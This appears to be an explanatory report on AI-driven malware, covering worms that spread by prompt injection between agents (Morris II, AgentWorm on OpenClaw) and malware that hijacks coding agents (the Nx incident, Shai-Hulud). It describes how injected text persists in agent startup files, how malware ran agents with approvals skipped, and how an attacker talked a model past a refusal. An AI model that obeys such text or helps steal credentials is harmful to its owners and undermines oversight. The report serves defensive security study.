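# AI-driven malware that takes over existing agents or installs its own: how it could work and what limits it

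## What AI-driven malware is and how it differs from earlier worms

Malware is software written to act against the person whose computer it runs on. It may steal passwords, lock files for ransom or do little more than spread. AI-driven malware uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to decide what to do next while it runs. It can gain access to a model by taking over an AI assistant that the victim already has or by installing its own. Most malware instead follows steps that its author set in advance, and it carries out the same steps on every machine it reaches.

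### Basic terms

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, so that it can act on a computer over many steps. An agent asked to book a train ticket can open a browser, compare fares, fill in the form and pay. The ordinary software around the model is its *harness*, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions. In a coding assistant, the harness runs the code the model writes and returns any error messages to the model.

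A trained model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who has the file can run the model. For example, a laptop with the weights on its disk can run the model without an internet connection. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and it takes memory and computing power.

An *open-weight model*, such as Alibaba's Qwen, is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. A *hosted model* runs on a provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through an account, as they do with ChatGPT. A model can be both, and many people use Qwen through a hosting company. The difference matters to defenders because a provider can close an attacker's account, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

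A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, unlike an infected attachment that someone has to open. Many worms rely on an *exploit*, a method or piece of code that uses a software flaw to gain access. For example, a doctored photograph can contain an exploit that makes the viewing program run hidden code. Each step from an infected machine to the next, such as from a receptionist's computer to a file server, is a *hop*. A *replica* is a working copy of the malware on the new machine, not just a file stored on its disk. It can act by itself, so it keeps running even if someone unplugs the machine it came from.

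*Prompt injection* is text placed in what an agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions. For example, a man might ask his assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant does so, it has become a *hijacked agent*, a victim's own agent that an attacker has redirected to another purpose. An *implanted agent* is one that malware installs on a machine it has compromised. A family that never set up an AI assistant could have one running on their home computer and working for the attacker.

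### How three earlier worms spread

A conventional worm repeatedly looks for other machines it can reach, tries its methods of breaking in, copies itself across and starts the copy, which then does the same. If each copy infects more than one further machine, the number of infected machines grows quickly.

The Morris worm, released on the evening of 2 November 1988, is the classic case. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes four ways it got into machines. Two used flaws in standard software. A program that looked up information about users did not check the length of the messages it received, so an overlong message could overwrite part of its memory. A mail program had a testing option that accepted commands from outside, and many administrators left it switched on. The worm also guessed passwords from lists of common words, and some sites reported that this quickly broke more than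 half of their passwords. Finally, it used "trusted" logins, which let people move between machines without typing a password again.

The worm could do only what its author had prepared. Its attack on the lookup program worked on VAX computers but crashed the program on Sun machines, because the worm carried the necessary code only for the VAX.

People at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm by early the next morning. The Berkeley group had interim steps for halting it less than twelve hours after its discovery, and posted patches for the software flaws that evening. The worm had infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, and university experts cleared it from most sites within two days. The patches did not fix weak passwords or trusted logins. For those, Spafford recommended hiding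 the encrypted password file from ordinary users and replacing the remote-access system.

WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017, was ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. It spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2017), and it added patches for Windows XP and other old versions on 13 May. Machines with the March patch were not vulnerable to the exploit, according to MS-ISAC's *Cyber Alert* (2017), a notice from a US body that shares warnings about cyber threats. Britain's National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that every infected organisation in the National Health Service had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but did not have the patch installed.

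WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. A kill switch, rather than patching, halted the outbreak. The program tried to contact a particular internet domain and stopped if the domain responded. A security researcher activated the domain that same evening, and machines infected afterwards did not lock.

NotPetya, which followed on 27 June 2017, could infect even fully patched computers, as *Petya/NotPetya* from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, pointed out. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) traced its delivery to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting program whose development systems the attackers had entered by mid-April. Inside a network, NotPetya could use the same exploit as WannaCry and a second one against the same part of Windows, both of which the March patch covered. But its most effective method in most cases was to steal login details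 from an infected machine and use them, with Windows's own administration tools, to enter others. Microsoft (2017) found that the malware used its exploits only when its other ways of spreading had failed. Besides patching, CISA recommended fewer administrator accounts, no direct connections between workstations, and separate networks for separate functions.

So patching was only part of what stopped the old worms. But all three had a fixed set of methods. Once analysts had a copy of the program, they could list its methods and block each one with a patch, a better password or a tighter permission.

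### What changes when a model chooses the next step

In a worm steered by a model, the model proposes how to enter each machine, instead of the program following a built-in list of methods. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "generated logic" and the older design "encoded logic". The harness collects information about a target, such as which services it runs, and passes it to the model. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. If the attempt failed, the model can use that result to propose something else. The worm still finds machines, enters them and copies itself, as in 1988, but its method of entry can differ from one machine to the next and may be one its author never thought of.

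A patch still closes the path it was written for, but the malware can look for another. Analysts also learn less from a captured copy than they used to, because it contains a harness and perhaps a model, but no full list of attacks. The time between a patch and an attack may also shrink. WannaCry arrived 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it, and both still found many unpatched machines. Malware that can work out an attack from a newly published security notice does not have to wait for a person to add an exploit. The test worm that Guan and colleagues built in a sealed network worked out attacks this way for three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

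They also argue that a worm that tailors its own attacks would expose ordinary targets to the kind of attack that only valuable ones used to face. Skilled human teams have long been able to tailor an attack to one organisation, but the work was slow and expensive, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Earlier worms cost little per victim but could infect only machines that were vulnerable to their exploits.

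In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who did not take part in the work, said that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, but "because this is AI powered, it can learn." The worm learns only in the sense that its harness keeps notes on what the agent has found and tried, and the model reads them before its next move. The model's weights do not change, so the model itself does not become more capable as the worm spreads.

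Like earlier worms, AI-driven malware can only use weaknesses that exist and that it can reach. The National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls facing the internet would have guarded health organisations against WannaCry whether or not they had patched. This kind of defence does not depend on knowing which exploit will come next, so it should keep much of its value against generated attacks. AI-driven malware also needs more computing resources than older worms. The small program that the Morris worm sent ahead of itself was 99 lines long, whereas an agent needs inference, either on a provider's servers or on a machine with enough memory. Models small enough to run on a single graphics processor (the chip that does most AI computing) also make mistakes. Guan and colleagues list faulty code, repeated attempts at an attack that has already failed, and confusion about which connection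 leads to which target, though they also found that a good harness makes up for much of this.

### Five things that headlines merge

News coverage uses "AI malware" for very different things, some of which involve no AI. One research paper even tied WannaCry to generative AI, though the publisher later withdrew the paper. *AI malware*, an article from the security company Expel, quotes Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who activated WannaCry's kill switch, pointing out that the attack came in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. It helps to distinguish five arrangements, because each depends on something different and so fails in a different way.

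Some people use a chatbot to help write malware that does not itself contain a model. This malware behaves like any other, and the same defences apply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state group that used Google's Gemini model while developing its own tools. A script the group pasted into Gemini contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

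Some malware queries a model while running and uses the answer. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributes to the Russian state group APT28, posed as an image generator. It queried a hosted Qwen model for Windows commands to gather documents and system details, ran whatever commands came back and sent the results to the attackers. Google identified it in June 2025 and called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in live operations. The model controlled little, because the goal and the order of steps were fixed and no results went back to it for a second try, so PROMPTSTEAL was not an agent by the definition above.

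Some malware *uses the victim's agent*, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a model or an account. QUIETVAULT, another program in Google's 2025 survey, stole developers' login tokens and then used AI command-line tools already on the machine to search for more secrets. The agent runs with the victim's permissions, so what it can reach depends on what the victim has allowed.

Malware could install an agent that calls a hosted model, with the harness running on the infected machine and the model running at a provider. The nearest known example is PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the screen and acts on the reply, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. Such malware can use strong models, but it needs a working connection and an account that the provider has not closed. It may also leave traces, because programs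 that call a hosted model in this way tend to contain embedded account keys and stored prompts. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, from the security company SentinelOne, describes how the company's researchers found unknown samples by searching files for these traces.

Some malware could carry its own model's weights and run inference on victims' hardware, so no provider could cut it off. However, the file would be large, and the malware would need machines capable of running the model. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future wrote in its undated review *AI Malware* that it knew of no confirmed case on victims' computers, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built ran only in their laboratory.

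Counts of "AI malware" depend heavily on which kinds the counter includes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples of AI-enabled malware in August 2026 and found that only 12 had appeared on its customers' systems. The rest were demonstrations, security tests, and ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product. Unit 42 sees only its own customers' systems, so 12 is a minimum.

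AI help for human attackers can become routine while malware that directs itself stays rare, so two 2026 reports that seem to conflict can both be right. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. Recorded Future (2026) reviewed the first half of the year and found attackers mostly using AI to improve existing malware and intrusions, with few signs of fully autonomous attacks.

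The security company Sophos uses a broader split, between malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. A faked voice on the telephone clearly belongs in the first category, and an attack on a company's chatbot in the second. A hijacked agent fits both, since the attacker first targets the victim's AI and then uses it. This is one reason an organisation can overlook the problem, because the people who manage its AI tools and the people who watch for malware may each assume the other group is responsible.

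### Capability and propensity

Discussions of such malware often confuse capability, which is what a model can do when instructed, with propensity, which is what it would do unprompted. In a capability test, researchers tell a model to spread across a network, give it the tools, and count the machines it reaches. To test propensity, they give it an unrelated task and an opportunity to copy itself elsewhere, then observe whether it does. Guan and colleagues ran a capability test, so their results are no evidence that a model would start a worm by itself.

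Developers train hosted models to refuse many harmful requests, but attackers can get around these refusals. Google's 2025 survey describes an attacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini refused, but after the attacker claimed to be in a hacking competition, it gave information that could help to exploit the system. With an open-weight model, no provider can notice the attempt or close the account afterwards.

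For a defender who faces a human attacker, a model's propensity matters much less than its capability. The attacker supplies the motive, and an agent hijacked by prompt injection can do damage without having aims of its own. The following chapters are mainly about how much of an attack a model can carry out once a person has chosen to release the malware and set its goal.

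## Taking over agents through the text they read

Prompt injection can spread from agent to agent as a worm if the injected text includes an instruction to pass it on and other agents read what the infected agent sends. Each agent passes the text on with its ordinary tools, so the attacker does not need an exploit. The attacker only needs a way to put text where an agent will read it, whereas malware that calls an agent on a machine must already be running there.

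### Why an agent can mistake data for instructions

Programmers could fix the flaw that let the Morris worm in through an overlong message, because ordinary software can check a message's length and keep it separate from the program's instructions. A language model has no comparable separation. The harness joins the developer's rules, the owner's request, the agent's notes and whatever its tools have just fetched into one input, and the model works out the next step from all of it. A request for a file looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or from a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context whether to act on it.

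To help models decide which instructions to follow, developers train them to give text from some sources priority over text from others. The harness labels each piece of text by its source, such as the user or a tool. This training makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction, but the model learns a tendency that can fail, unlike a rule enforced by ordinary software.

The labels also have to be correct. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested injection on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running a personal agent that can use a computer, read email and take part in chats. OpenClaw passed group-chat messages to the model labelled as the user's, whoever sent them. All five models tested carried out the attacker's request in all 15 group-chat cases. The attack worked even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. This error is in the harness,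 so OpenClaw's developers can fix it without waiting for a better model.

### What a message needs in order to spread

An ordinary prompt injection affects one victim. Injected text spreads only if an agent reads it, obeys it and passes it on through a channel that other agents read. Suppose a wedding planner's agent shares a group chat with the agents of a florist, a caterer and a hotel, and a stranger with access to the chat posts such text.

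The planner's agent first has to read the message. It may be set to ignore anything not addressed to it, a filter may remove the text, or someone may delete the post before the agent next checks the chat.

Even if the agent reads the attacker's text, the model may classify the request as suspicious, or treat it as information about what somebody wants and do nothing. If the model tries to comply, it may lack the tool it needs, or the harness may pause until the planner approves the action.

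An attacker's instruction usually disappears when the session ends, because the agent starts the next one with fresh text. To last longer, the instruction has to get into something the agent will read again, such as a memory file. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes three events that happen in order: the agent writes attacker-influenced text to a file, later reads the file back, and then takes a high-risk action such as running a command or sending a message. A defender can interrupt the sequence at any of the three. Many agents also start up on a schedule to look for work, so they may reread an infected file when nobody is watching.

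The planner's agent then has to send the text somewhere another agent will read it. If it can write only to the planner, or if everyone else in the chat is a person, the spread stops there. Agents also summarise and rephrase what they pass along, so an explicit instruction can become a vague suggestion after passing through a few of them. The florist's agent may also run a different model, with different permissions, that does not follow the instruction.

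If *n* new agents read what each infected agent sends, and a fraction *p* of them become infected and pass the text on, each infection causes *n* × *p* new ones on average. The outbreak grows if that number is above one and dies out if it stays below one. For example, a message that infects 90% of the agents that read it will still die out if each infected agent reaches only one new agent, because *n* × *p* is 0.9.

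### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Stav Cohen and colleagues introduced the first well-known worm of this kind in 2024 and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up related ones when drafting a reply. A poisoned email could enter this store, come up in a later search and cause the assistant to copy the email into its reply. The recipient's assistant would then store that copy.

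Morris II needed no click from the victim, but it controlled what the assistant wrote rather than the assistant itself. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that the infection lasted only while the assistant kept retrieving the poisoned email, and that the Morris II experiments used simplified assistants in a closed test environment.

*Prompt Infection*, which Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published later in 2024, applied the idea to groups of agents that divide a job between them. One agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so an instruction to copy the text onward can pass from agent to agent. Both experiments showed that text could replicate through language models, but the attacks had to suit the system they targeted. Zha and Wang list this dependence on hand-built, platform-specific attacks as a limit of the earlier worms.

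### AgentWorm on the OpenClaw platform

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm on unmodified OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026 by the project's own count. They called the worm ClawWorm in the first version of their paper and AgentWorm in the latest. Each OpenClaw agent has files of standing instructions, which the harness loads at every start without checking who wrote them. The worm tries to get an agent to add the attacker's text to one of these files. If it succeeds, the agent carries out the attacker's task whenever it starts, and repeats the text in chats it shares with other agents.

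The researchers tried three routes of infection. In the first, an infected agent posted a link and the next agent fetched the attacker's web page. In the second, the infected agent recommended a skill, an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace. In the third and most direct, it sent the text itself in the chat. They combined each route with three tasks: collecting details about the computer, wasting its processing power, and fetching further orders from a website.

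In the first version, the agents ran on one physical computer and could communicate only through a simulated group chat. The researchers installed the skill packages in advance, infected one agent by hand and then let the agents interact. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and sent the text onward.

The paper describes infection from "a single message", but an infected agent could make up to three attempts on each victim, with up to four turns of conversation in each, so a person or a filter would have had several chances to notice. The researchers also counted the text as passed on if the infected agent sent it, or something close to it, when a newcomer joined a fresh chat, even if the newcomer did not become infected. The headline success rate therefore measures how often one agent sent the text on, and is weaker evidence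 of how far an outbreak would spread.

A smaller experiment did follow whole chains, using the direct route and one model. Three of the five chains reached the maximum of five hops, and the other two broke after two and three hops. Overall, 20 of 22 attempted hops succeeded. All ten attempts at the first two hops worked, but only ten of the twelve later attempts did, as the agents' rewording weakened the text. A web page or skill package does not degrade like this, because no model rewrites it between hops. Five chains are too few to give a reliable rate for longer outbreaks.

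Restarting an infected agent did not remove the infection. In three trials with five restarts each, the text was still in the file every time, and the agent carried out its task after 12 of the 15 restarts. To remove the infection, someone has to find the altered file and restore it, which no agent in these trials did by itself.

### Why its success rate is given as 85%, 64.5% or 63%

The first version of the paper gave an 85% success rate in 180 trials with one model, MiniMax M2.5. The latest gives 63% in 2,250 trials with five models. Both versions use the same three routes and three tasks, so most of the difference probably comes from the additional models, some of which resist better.

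Some sources give a figure of 64.5%. This fits the average for the four models on which the researchers tested defences (MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), which the latest version rounds to 65%. The figure most likely dates from before they added the fifth model. The four-model and five-model averages imply that the fifth model's own rate was in the fifties.

| Route | First version, one model | Latest version, four of its five models |
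|---|---|---|
| Web page | 80% | 54% |
| Skill package | 95% | 81% |
| Direct message | 80% | 59% |
| All routes | 85% | 65% |

The skill route was the most successful in both versions, and all five models were vulnerable to it. Its success rate against MiniMax M2.5 fell only slightly, from 95% in the first version to 91% in the latest, which supports the explanation that the mix of models lowered the average. Some of the other models often refused to carry out a planted task even after the text had entered their startup file. An agent that refuses does not harm its own machine but may still pass the text to other agents.

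The 63% figure is the better single estimate because it comes from more trials and more models. It is still an average over a particular set of models, so an organisation that runs only one of them could face a much higher or lower risk.

### How defences changed the results

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding warnings to the agents' standing instructions, taken from advice that OpenClaw users share. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate across the four models from 65% to 55%. A rule to treat outside content as data brought it to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing the agent's own files at a stranger's request brought it to 37%. But once an agent was infected, the warnings sat in the same file as the attacker's text, so the model had two sets of instructions with equal standing and often followed the more specific one.

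Restricting which commands agents could run stopped them from carrying out any of the attacker's tasks. They still saved the attacker's text in 75% of trials (79% without the restriction) and passed it on in 70% (76% without). The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". A defender who looked only for harmful commands would not notice that the text was still spreading.

Running the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment whose changes are discarded when the session ends, cut the attack's success rate to zero at every stage. OpenClaw already offered this setting, but none of the 82 readable configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had it switched on. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, so the share of all users who turn it on is unknown.

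The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed platform, though less well. Hermes scans skill packages when a user installs them, and this scan blocked the original attack every time. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the attack through skills on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it, so some infected agents never loaded the harmful part.

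### Spread between different platforms

An attacker could reach more victims if one message worked on several kinds of agent. Zha and Wang tested three open-source platforms, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. A message spread over three hops on each platform and over three hops in a chain that crossed platforms. The agents shared a chat channel, and nobody intervened after the first message.

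In one test, an infected agent with few permissions passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands, and that second agent did what the attacker wanted. Restricting what an agent exposed to strangers can do is therefore not enough if a more powerful agent trusts its messages.

Which stages worked depended on the agent's permissions. An agent with messaging switched off could stay infected but could not infect others, while one with file writing switched off could pass the text on but did not keep it. Preventing both persistence and spread required switching off both permissions, which also stopped much of the agent's legitimate work.

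The result is good evidence that a worm of this kind can cross between platforms, but it does not show how often one would. Zha and Wang used only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small and now old models. They reported that both complied 100% of the time but did not give the number of trials.

### What the laboratory tests leave out

Agents in real use vary more than those in the experiments. Some may run current hosted models and others old open-weight ones, and some users may have changed the default settings. A message that works well on one combination of model and settings may fail on another. Resistant agents also protect vulnerable agents further along the chain, because they don't pass the text on. The AgentWorm tests measured how vulnerable each model was, but not how an outbreak would spread through a mixed group.

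Zhang and colleagues estimated how far an infection would spread using a standard epidemic model of 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others. When owners rarely cleaned infected agents, the share of infected agents settled at 95% to 97%. With frequent cleaning, it settled between 37% and 58%, depending on the agents' language model, and the infection died out if each agent had only one contact. These estimates assume that the attack succeeds as often in ordinary chats as in the laboratory. The researchers expect it to succeed less often, because other messages would compete for the agent's attention and platforms might cut or filter the text.

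People were also missing. A human member of a group chat might question a post that asks agents to change their own settings, and an owner who has to approve each change to a file could refuse it. But one OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and lowered the approval setting. Someone who approves dozens of harmless requests each day may also approve a harmful one without reading it.

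Large providers can filter what their models read. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models trained to recognise attacks, alongside its Claude browser agent. They scan for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive page elements, and change the agent's behaviour when they find one. A provider might also notice the same text reaching thousands of accounts and block it for all of them, a defence that a test with a handful of agents cannot measure. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home has no such protection unless they set it up themselves.

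### How well current models resist injection

Early in 2026, skilled attackers could still hijack every leading model through the text it read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, which matters for a worm because its text has to work on agents its author has never seen.

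Where the text appears can matter as much as the choice of model. In the OpenClaw tests by Zhao and colleagues, 10.7% of the 169 attacks overall succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the other three models in between. Attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, while attacks through a file on disk ranged from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5. Every attack in a group chat succeeded. The experiment measured only takeover, not whether a hijacked agent would pass the text on.

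An attack that usually fails can still succeed if it is repeated many times. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A worm can easily repeat its attempts, particularly in a chat that an agent reads all day.

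Models' resistance to these attacks improved quickly during 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recurring public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, whose scenarios include stealing private data, destroying files and making unintended payments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser test, which had 129 scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

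OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports similar results. In internal tests, the share of injection attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means successful attacks fell from about one in 27 attempts to one in 476. OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated system that it also uses in training, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often than these did.

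Newer models have not always resisted prompt injection better than older ones. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticised Anthropic for placing weaker results beneath a reassuring headline, including a decline in how well Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocked injection. The later Fable 5.1 improved again, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of its system card. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, and the 2026 results are consistent with that, since very few of them show zero successful attacks.

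But models can stop a worm without resisting every attack. At AgentWorm's average rate of 63%, an infected agent would need to reach only two others for the outbreak to grow. At 2%, it would need to reach more than 50, and at the rate in OpenAI's internal test, more than 476. These comparisons are rough, because the tests used different attacks and repeated attempts would lower the numbers. They still suggest that a worm using text alone would have difficulty spreading among agents that run the best current models with correctly labelled input. It would spread far more easily among agents on older or cheaper models, especially where many of them share chats and can edit their own instructions.

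## Malware that uses an agent already on the machine

Malware that is already running on a machine can start the victim's agent and give it a task, just as the owner would, so the attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in an email or a chat. In the best-documented cases, the attacker got in through a poisoned software package, which is a trusted program or add-on to which someone has added malicious code. Developers install packages frequently, often through automated systems, and many have a coding agent on the same machine.

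### What an agent offers an attacker

A coding agent can usually read its owner's files, run commands and use services the owner is logged in to. Malware running under the same user account can often do much of this without the agent. The agent's permissions are therefore most useful to the malware when the owner has connected the agent to something else valuable, such as an email account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

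An agent also needs its own credentials, typically a key for its model provider, and often keeps them in settings files. A thief can copy the credentials without running the agent. By September 2026, the Shai-Hulud worms, described below, were searching 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

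The victim also pays the model provider for each request the malware makes. Because the requests come from the victim's account, the provider has no attacker's account to close.

A coding agent also routinely runs commands, changes files and contacts outside services, so malicious activity that goes through it may not look unusual. The cloud security company Wiz points out in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that a model can make malware more flexible and harder to recognise, but also gives it more ways to fail.

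### How the attacker got into Nx

Nx is a free tool for building and testing large software projects. When its compromise was reported in 2025, it had 4.6 million downloads a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes the compromise as one of the first documented attacks of this kind to abuse AI command-line tools.

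On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx using a stolen token, a string of characters that lets a program log in without a password. *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account by Strumpflohner, traces the theft to an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. The check could run part of a title as code, and an old default setting gave it permission to alter the project's files. The maintainers had already removed the check from their main code. They believe the attacker reached a copy in an outdated branch, according to their security advisory (reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*).

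The first malicious version appeared at 6:32 p.m. US Eastern time, and by 10:44 p.m. npm had taken down every malicious version of the main package. Those of two smaller Nx packages stayed up until early the next morning. The malicious versions had no provenance record (a signed statement of where a package was built), which helped the maintainers recognise them. But npm did not require one, so people could install these versions as usual.

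The malware ran as soon as the installation finished. Its fixed code collected GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, which are program settings that often contain passwords. It then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's account on GitHub, the site where many developers store their code. It also added a line to the victim's startup files that shut the computer down whenever they opened a new command window.

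The same malware looked for three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. It prompted any it found to search the disk and list potentially valuable files, and a hard-coded routine in the malware then uploaded those files. The first version mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The attacker rewrote the instructions at least twice that evening, and one of the rewrites led to more refusals.

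These requests reached the model as if the owner had typed them. Labelling text by its source helps against prompt injection but not here, because the harness can't tell the malware from the user. The model could judge the requests only by their content.

### How often the agents refused or failed

Wiz and the leaked-credential search company GitGuardian (2025) each analysed the stolen data, although GitHub quickly deleted most of the repositories that held it.

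| | GitGuardian | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Victims examined | 1,079 systems | more than 1,000 of over 1,700 users |
| Had a coding agent | 33% | about 50% |
| Agent did as asked | 95 of 366 systems (26%) | under a quarter of cases |

The two companies used different samples and defined success differently. GitGuardian counted systems where an agent wrote the list of files, while Wiz counted cases where the agent's work led to stolen data. Both found that the agents failed about three times in four. Between half and two-thirds of victims had no agent the malware could use. A package that installs its own agent avoids this problem, as in the Cline incident described in the next chapter.

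GitGuardian suggested that many agents had refused, and some replied that the request looked like an attempt to collect credentials. Wiz's breakdown shows that refusal was only one cause of failure. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because its default settings kept it inside the current working folder. Some victims' accounts had run out of credit or had invalid logins. The malware tried to start the agents in a mode that skips approval requests, but on some machines Claude would not enter that mode until the user agreed. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

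A better-worded request might have avoided some of the refusals, but the harness enforces the limit to one folder whatever the model decides. These figures describe the agents of August 2025. Current models are better at long searches, so fewer attempts might fail today because the model lacks the ability. Neither company's data can show whether refusals have increased to match.

### What the Nx attacker stole

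Wiz found more than 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded from 225 users with the agents' help. The files contained fewer than 100 distinct working credentials, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms, and Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency files. The malware's fixed code leaked more than 2,000 verified credentials, so the agents added at most about one for every twenty it took, and the attack would have done nearly all of its damage without them. An ordinary program can also search a disk for promising file names. A model could in principle recognise a valuable file with an unfamiliar name, but there is little sign in the Nx results that this happened.

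The worst damage began later, on 28 August, when someone used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 still worked. Starting on 31 August, the attacker used two more compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation. Wiz traced the 28 August publication to a simple script and found no sign of an agent.

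This second phase was possible because deleting the leaked files did not cancel the tokens in them. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first repositories. After GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk, some time before the evening of 30 August, about 5% still worked. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and most had not known about it.

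The Nx maintainers stopped using long-lived publishing tokens. Each release must now come from their own build system, and a person must approve it with a second login factor. These measures would have blocked the theft whether or not the malware used an agent.

### Shai-Hulud, which needed no model

Three weeks later, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. According to ramimac's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the attacker used npm tokens that had leaked in the Nx incident. The worm searched each infected machine for credentials and sent them to the attacker. If it found a developer's npm login, it used the login to publish infected versions of that developer's other packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 compromised packages.

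The worm reached each new machine when a developer or build system installed an infected package in the normal course of work. It didn't need a software flaw to get in, because npm accepted the stolen login. It also didn't need a model, because publishing a package takes the same few steps for every developer.

A second version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared on 24 November 2025. It took over 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). A week later, Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reported that victims' data had appeared in more than 30,000 public repositories, much of it duplicated. The data included up to 400,000 distinct strings that looked like secrets. Only about 2.5% of them were verified, and more than half of those were login tokens that soon expire.

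In Wiz's data, 23% of the infections were on developers' computers. The rest were on automated build machines, where a worm that needed a personal coding agent would probably have found one less often. Two packages accounted for over 60% of infections, so quickly removing a few popular packages could have prevented most of them.

Fixed code also had a disadvantage for the attacker. Shai-Hulud 2.0 was supposed to steal the contents of the stores where companies keep passwords for their cloud services, but Wiz found that the file meant for this data was always empty, most likely because of a programming error. The worm repeated the failure on every machine. An agent that received an error message might have tried something else, so a model could plausibly have increased the damage. The worm still spread further than any known malware that relies on a model.

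### The 2026 worms and coding agents

Worms of this kind became common in 2026. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported in August that ChainDrop, a variant of Shai-Hulud, had infected more than 1,300 npm packages that summer. In each of the year's main outbreaks, a poisoned package stole publishing credentials and the worm used them to poison more packages, according to Trent (2026) in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. In September, a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented still got into four package releases, 111 days after it was last seen, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

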